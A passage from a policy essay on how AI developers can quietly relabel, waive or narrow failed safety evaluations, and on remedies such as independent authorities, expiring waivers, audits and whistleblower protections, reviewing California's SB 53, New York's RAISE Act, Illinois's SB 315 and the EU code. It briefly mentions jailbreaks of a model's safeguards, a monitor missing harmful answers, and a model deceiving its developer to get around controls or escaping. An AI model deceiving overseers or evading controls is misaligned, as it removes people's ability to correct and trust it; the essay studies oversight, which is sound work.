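Totals need the same care, because they are often all that senior people read. The developer could report how many blocking findings it had fixed, downgraded, waived and ruled out of scope, instead of reporting that none remain open. Reported this way, the falling number of Category 1 defects in the F-35 would have been much harder to misread.

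Record-keeping takes little effort, but staff may write less frankly if they expect a court to read the file. They can also evade the requirement by arguing in unrecorded calls, as happened between the FDA and Biogen, or by entering an empty reason, such as the F-35 board's "per direction". Requiring evidence with every downgrade makes empty reasons harder to use.

### Giving someone the power to refuse

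An independent authority needs the power to decide how serious a failure is and what the rules cover, as well as whether to grant a waiver, as the undeclared Starliner mishap showed. At the hypothetical developer, the authority would decide whether 8% is minor, whether the release may go ahead anyway, and whether a "research preview" falls outside the rule.

The authority causes delays and mistakenly refuses some approvals, and the company must pay salaries for people who know enough to judge. The company could let the chief executive overrule the authority, but only by signing written reasons and sending them to the board.

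A company can make the authority ineffective by appointing agreeable people to it or by telling them too little. One easy check is to publish how many requests the authority received and how many it refused. Fifty approvals in a row would justify a closer look, though they wouldn't prove that the authority was weak, since staff may hold back requests they expect it to refuse.

### Waivers that expire

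A waiver should state from the start what happens when it expires, so that nobody has to find the courage to enforce the deadline later. For example, it could require the developer to stop accepting new users if the model hasn't been retrained by day 90.

A limit on repeat waivers moves the decision to someone else when a problem persists. Lawrence Mulloy waived the shuttle's launch constraint for six flights in a row. If NASA had let him waive it only once and renew the waiver only once, the third launch would have needed approval from someone above him.

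Enforcing the deadline mainly hurts customers who have come to depend on the model, and their complaints may persuade the company to back down. A small first release makes the deadline more believable because fewer customers depend on the model. A developer can evade a limit on repeat waivers by giving the model a new version number and issuing a "first" waiver for it. The rule should therefore count waivers by defect, so that earlier waivers for the same 8% problem still count in the next version.

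### Auditing what has dropped out of sight

Auditors should sample the findings that someone downgraded, waived or excluded. If they look only at open problems, they will miss relabelling, because a relabelled problem is no longer open.

Suppose the developer has 200 findings on file and has downgraded or excluded 60 of them, six without good reason. An auditor who picks ten findings at random from all 200 has about a 27% chance of drawing at least one of the six. If the auditor picks the ten from the 60, the chance rises to 68% for the same amount of work.

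The auditor should also repeat some of the tests, as the engineers did at the Gujarat factories. This costs money and requires trusting outsiders with secrets. A developer can weaken the audit by choosing a lenient firm or by keeping a failure out of the 200.

### Protecting staff who report

If a developer relabels a failed run as a rehearsal, the people who ran it may be the only ones who know. A protected reporting channel lets them tell a regulator or the board without risking their jobs. The company has to investigate every report, including mistaken and malicious ones. A company can weaken this protection by covering only a few employees, or by dividing the work so that nobody sees both the test result and the release decision.

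Anthropic has had such a policy for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is useful because staff will often be unsure. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the test tasks named in its policy without amending the policy, although the wording could be read as requiring an amendment.

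### Grading a weakness by the harm it could allow

Auditors of companies listed in the United States examine internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in a company's accounts. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for this work, bases the severity of a weakness on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect an error, and on how large the error could be. Severity does not depend on whether an error has occurred, so auditors may not downgrade a weakness because nothing bad has happened yet, as managers often do.

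An auditor must call a missing check a "material weakness", the most serious grade, if there is a reasonable possibility that its absence would let through an error big enough to matter to investors. For example, if one employee can add a supplier to the system and pay it without anyone checking, the auditor must apply this test even if she has never stolen anything and the accounts are correct. A single material weakness obliges the auditor to give an adverse opinion on the company's controls, unless the company has restricted the audit, and management cannot waive this requirement.

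Several other rules in the standard block familiar moves:

- Small weaknesses that affect the same account can add up to a material one.
- Another control can make up for a weak one only if it is precise enough to catch a material error.
- Management must tell the auditor in writing about every weakness it has found, and whether it has resolved the important ones from earlier audits.
- If the company restricts what the auditor may examine, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.
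- A new control can replace a weak one in the assessment only after it has run long enough for the auditor to test it.

AI developers could grade failed evaluations the same way. The developer with the 8% result might also find that its automatic monitor misses a fifth of harmful answers and that nobody reads the monitor's alerts at weekends. Someone could call each finding minor by pointing to the other safeguards. Together, the findings mean that about 1.6% of prompts draw a harmful answer that the monitor misses, and that at weekends nobody is watching for any of the 8%.

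Under this approach, the lack of monitoring that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face unnoticed would have counted as equally serious before and after the break-in. OpenAI could still have argued that banning attackers' accounts made up for the jailbreaks of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, but it would have needed evidence that its investigators catch attackers in time. The PCAOB also ranks asking staff as the weakest kind of evidence and never accepts it alone as proof that a control works. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 was this kind of evidence, although it concerned the model's ability and not a control.

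The analogy is limited because an AI developer can't set an upper limit on the damage a flaw might cause. An accountant usually can, because a company can seldom overstate an account by more than the amount it has recorded. People can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any AI flaw, and if every finding got the top grade, the grades would be useless. Much would depend on the words "reasonable possibility", and experts disagree about what is reasonably possible. Companies would also still have a motive to argue that a weakness falls just below the top grade, since auditors don't have to search for lesser ones.

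### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may not make materially misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

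The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a breach or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed it anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a hidden test result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

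The law's rule on incidents is nearly the reverse of the accounting standard. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model escapes without deceiving or hurting anyone, the developer may not have to report it, so the state could fail to learn of near misses that give warning before anyone is hurt.

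### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's, with a few stricter terms. Developers must describe their frameworks "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation. A new state office, which developers fund, can write further rules on reporting and publication. The act doesn't require audits and has no whistleblower section.

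Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits. These begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor reviews the developer's compliance once a year and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), assesses the developer's internal controls.

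The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, which Wilson Sonsini says includes unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the report must cover any material deviations from the requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It also sends both to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

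These are good terms, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform there. Illinois could follow that reform by assigning auditors at random and having a second team repeat some of their work.

Illinois also protects whistleblowers, including through an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already contains very similar duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois channel as going beyond California's approach.

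An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required audits from 2030. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, that date was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed the requirement, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows. Two other California bills addressed the supply of auditors. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct.

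An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 threatens all the state laws. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### What the state laws catch

| Move | How a state law could catch it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
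| Regrade the finding | An Illinois auditor can read the internal file | The developer still defines its grades |
| Waive the criterion | The developer must comply with its framework | The framework can allow waivers |
| Replace the measure or move the limit | The developer must publish material changes with a justification | The change can come after the result |
| Narrow the scope | A court or auditor can reject the developer's reading | Vague wording makes the reading hard to reject |
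| Grant a conditional pass | An Illinois auditor can check whether the developer kept a promise in its framework | The framework needn't set deadlines for repairs |
| Use another approval route | New and "substantially modified" models need a report | The developer's framework sets out how it decides what is substantial |
| Never record a failure | Whistleblowers can report it in California and Illinois | New York's act does not protect them |

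Calling a release "experimental" would work less well under SB 53 than it did for Google in 2025. A developer must publish its report when it makes a new model available for others to use, whatever it calls the release. But the law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer could try to claim that exemption for a public "experiment", though the argument would be weak if anyone could use the model for ordinary work.

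The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much compliance can depend on a framework's wording. Under SB 53, good faith can excuse a misleading statement, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. If a court preferred the plain reading of the framework a developer had chosen to comply with the law, the developer's sincere belief in another reading might not protect it.

### The freedom to rewrite the rule

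The largest gap arises when a developer changes its own criterion. Suppose its published limit is 5% on 1 March, and its model scores 8% the next day. On 3 March it raises the limit to 10% and releases the model with a report that gives the 8% result. It publishes the revised framework and a justification on 2 April.

The developer appears to have complied with SB 53. It followed the framework in force on the day of release, disclosed the result and met the 30-day deadline for justifying the change, which New York's act also sets. Neither law requires the justification to include evidence that the risk is lower, so "the old limit was impractical" might be enough. DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so a developer could argue that reinterpreting an old rule isn't a change.

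The Illinois audit would not obviously help. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor tests compliance with the law's section on frameworks and makes recommendations. An auditor might criticise the change to the rule, but a developer that meets the new 10% limit is still following its own rule.

Legislators had some reason to let companies change their own rules, since a company that couldn't correct a bad rule would avoid writing precise ones. Penalties for breaking these rules already tempt developers to do that, because promising less leaves them with fewer commitments they could be penalised for breaking.

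A narrower rule would keep most of the flexibility. A developer could apply a looser criterion only to models whose testing starts after the criterion is published, but could apply a stricter one immediately. If the old criterion was faulty, an independent authority could grant an exception for the model that failed it. In the example, the developer would have to retrain the failed model or ask the authority for an exception, and could use the 10% limit for its next model.

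### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies promise. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to define risk tiers in advance and justify accepting the remaining risk. They also give the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and reports on their models, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators.

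Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that moved its limit from 5% to 10% could therefore follow its new framework fully and still be in breach, if the Commission concluded that the model's risk was too high. The Commission would need technical staff to make that judgement, and the willingness to make it despite a probable dispute with a large company. The public may also see little of this. For the code, OpenAI publishes only a summary of its framework.

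### What companies have done voluntarily

Anthropic and OpenAI have both already promised to publish material changes to their frameworks and give reasons for them. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also promises to record why it accepts a model's remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This partly addresses the problem of waivers that never expire, because it gives a later reader a reason to reopen the decision. But under the framework, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts but doesn't have to, and a board committee receives material changes "for oversight" with no stated power to reject them.

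In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI. Evaluators inside a company could notice a failed run that was never recorded in the file. They could also come to identify with the people they work beside, as the FDA officials who spent a year on Biogen's analysis may have done. Their value would depend on who picks them, whether they can publish without permission, and whether anyone must stop when they object.

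OpenAI has proposed that developers should need a safety case before a training run may continue. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Starliner's critics thought NASA had failed to put that burden on Boeing. The proposal also adds a gate in the period before release, when a dangerous model may already be running inside the company. The developer pays for idle computers while reviewers read the case. A developer can write a persuasive case based on a weak test, so reviewers need the power to reject it and time to check its evidence.

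Later that September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's report describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but no fine. The external auditor could matter most if the companies give auditors access like that in the Illinois law, and do so before 2028.

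### Proposals for checking compliance

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an outside party regularly assess whether a developer follows its own framework. They compare options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who does the review, what the reviewer sees and how much the public learns. They acknowledge that reviews could leak sensitive information, cost money and damage a company's reputation. A company could start with a minimal review and expand it later, but it could also stop there and advertise that it had passed.

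*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make relabelling harder. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the level were published, readers could see how thorough the audit was, which they can't learn from a "pass" alone.

Neither proposal by itself settles what an auditor should do about a criterion that changed the week before. The auditor could report the model's result under every version of the criterion in force since testing began, which would not require a new law. For the hypothetical developer, the report would read "8%: fails the limit of 1 March, passes the limit of 3 March".
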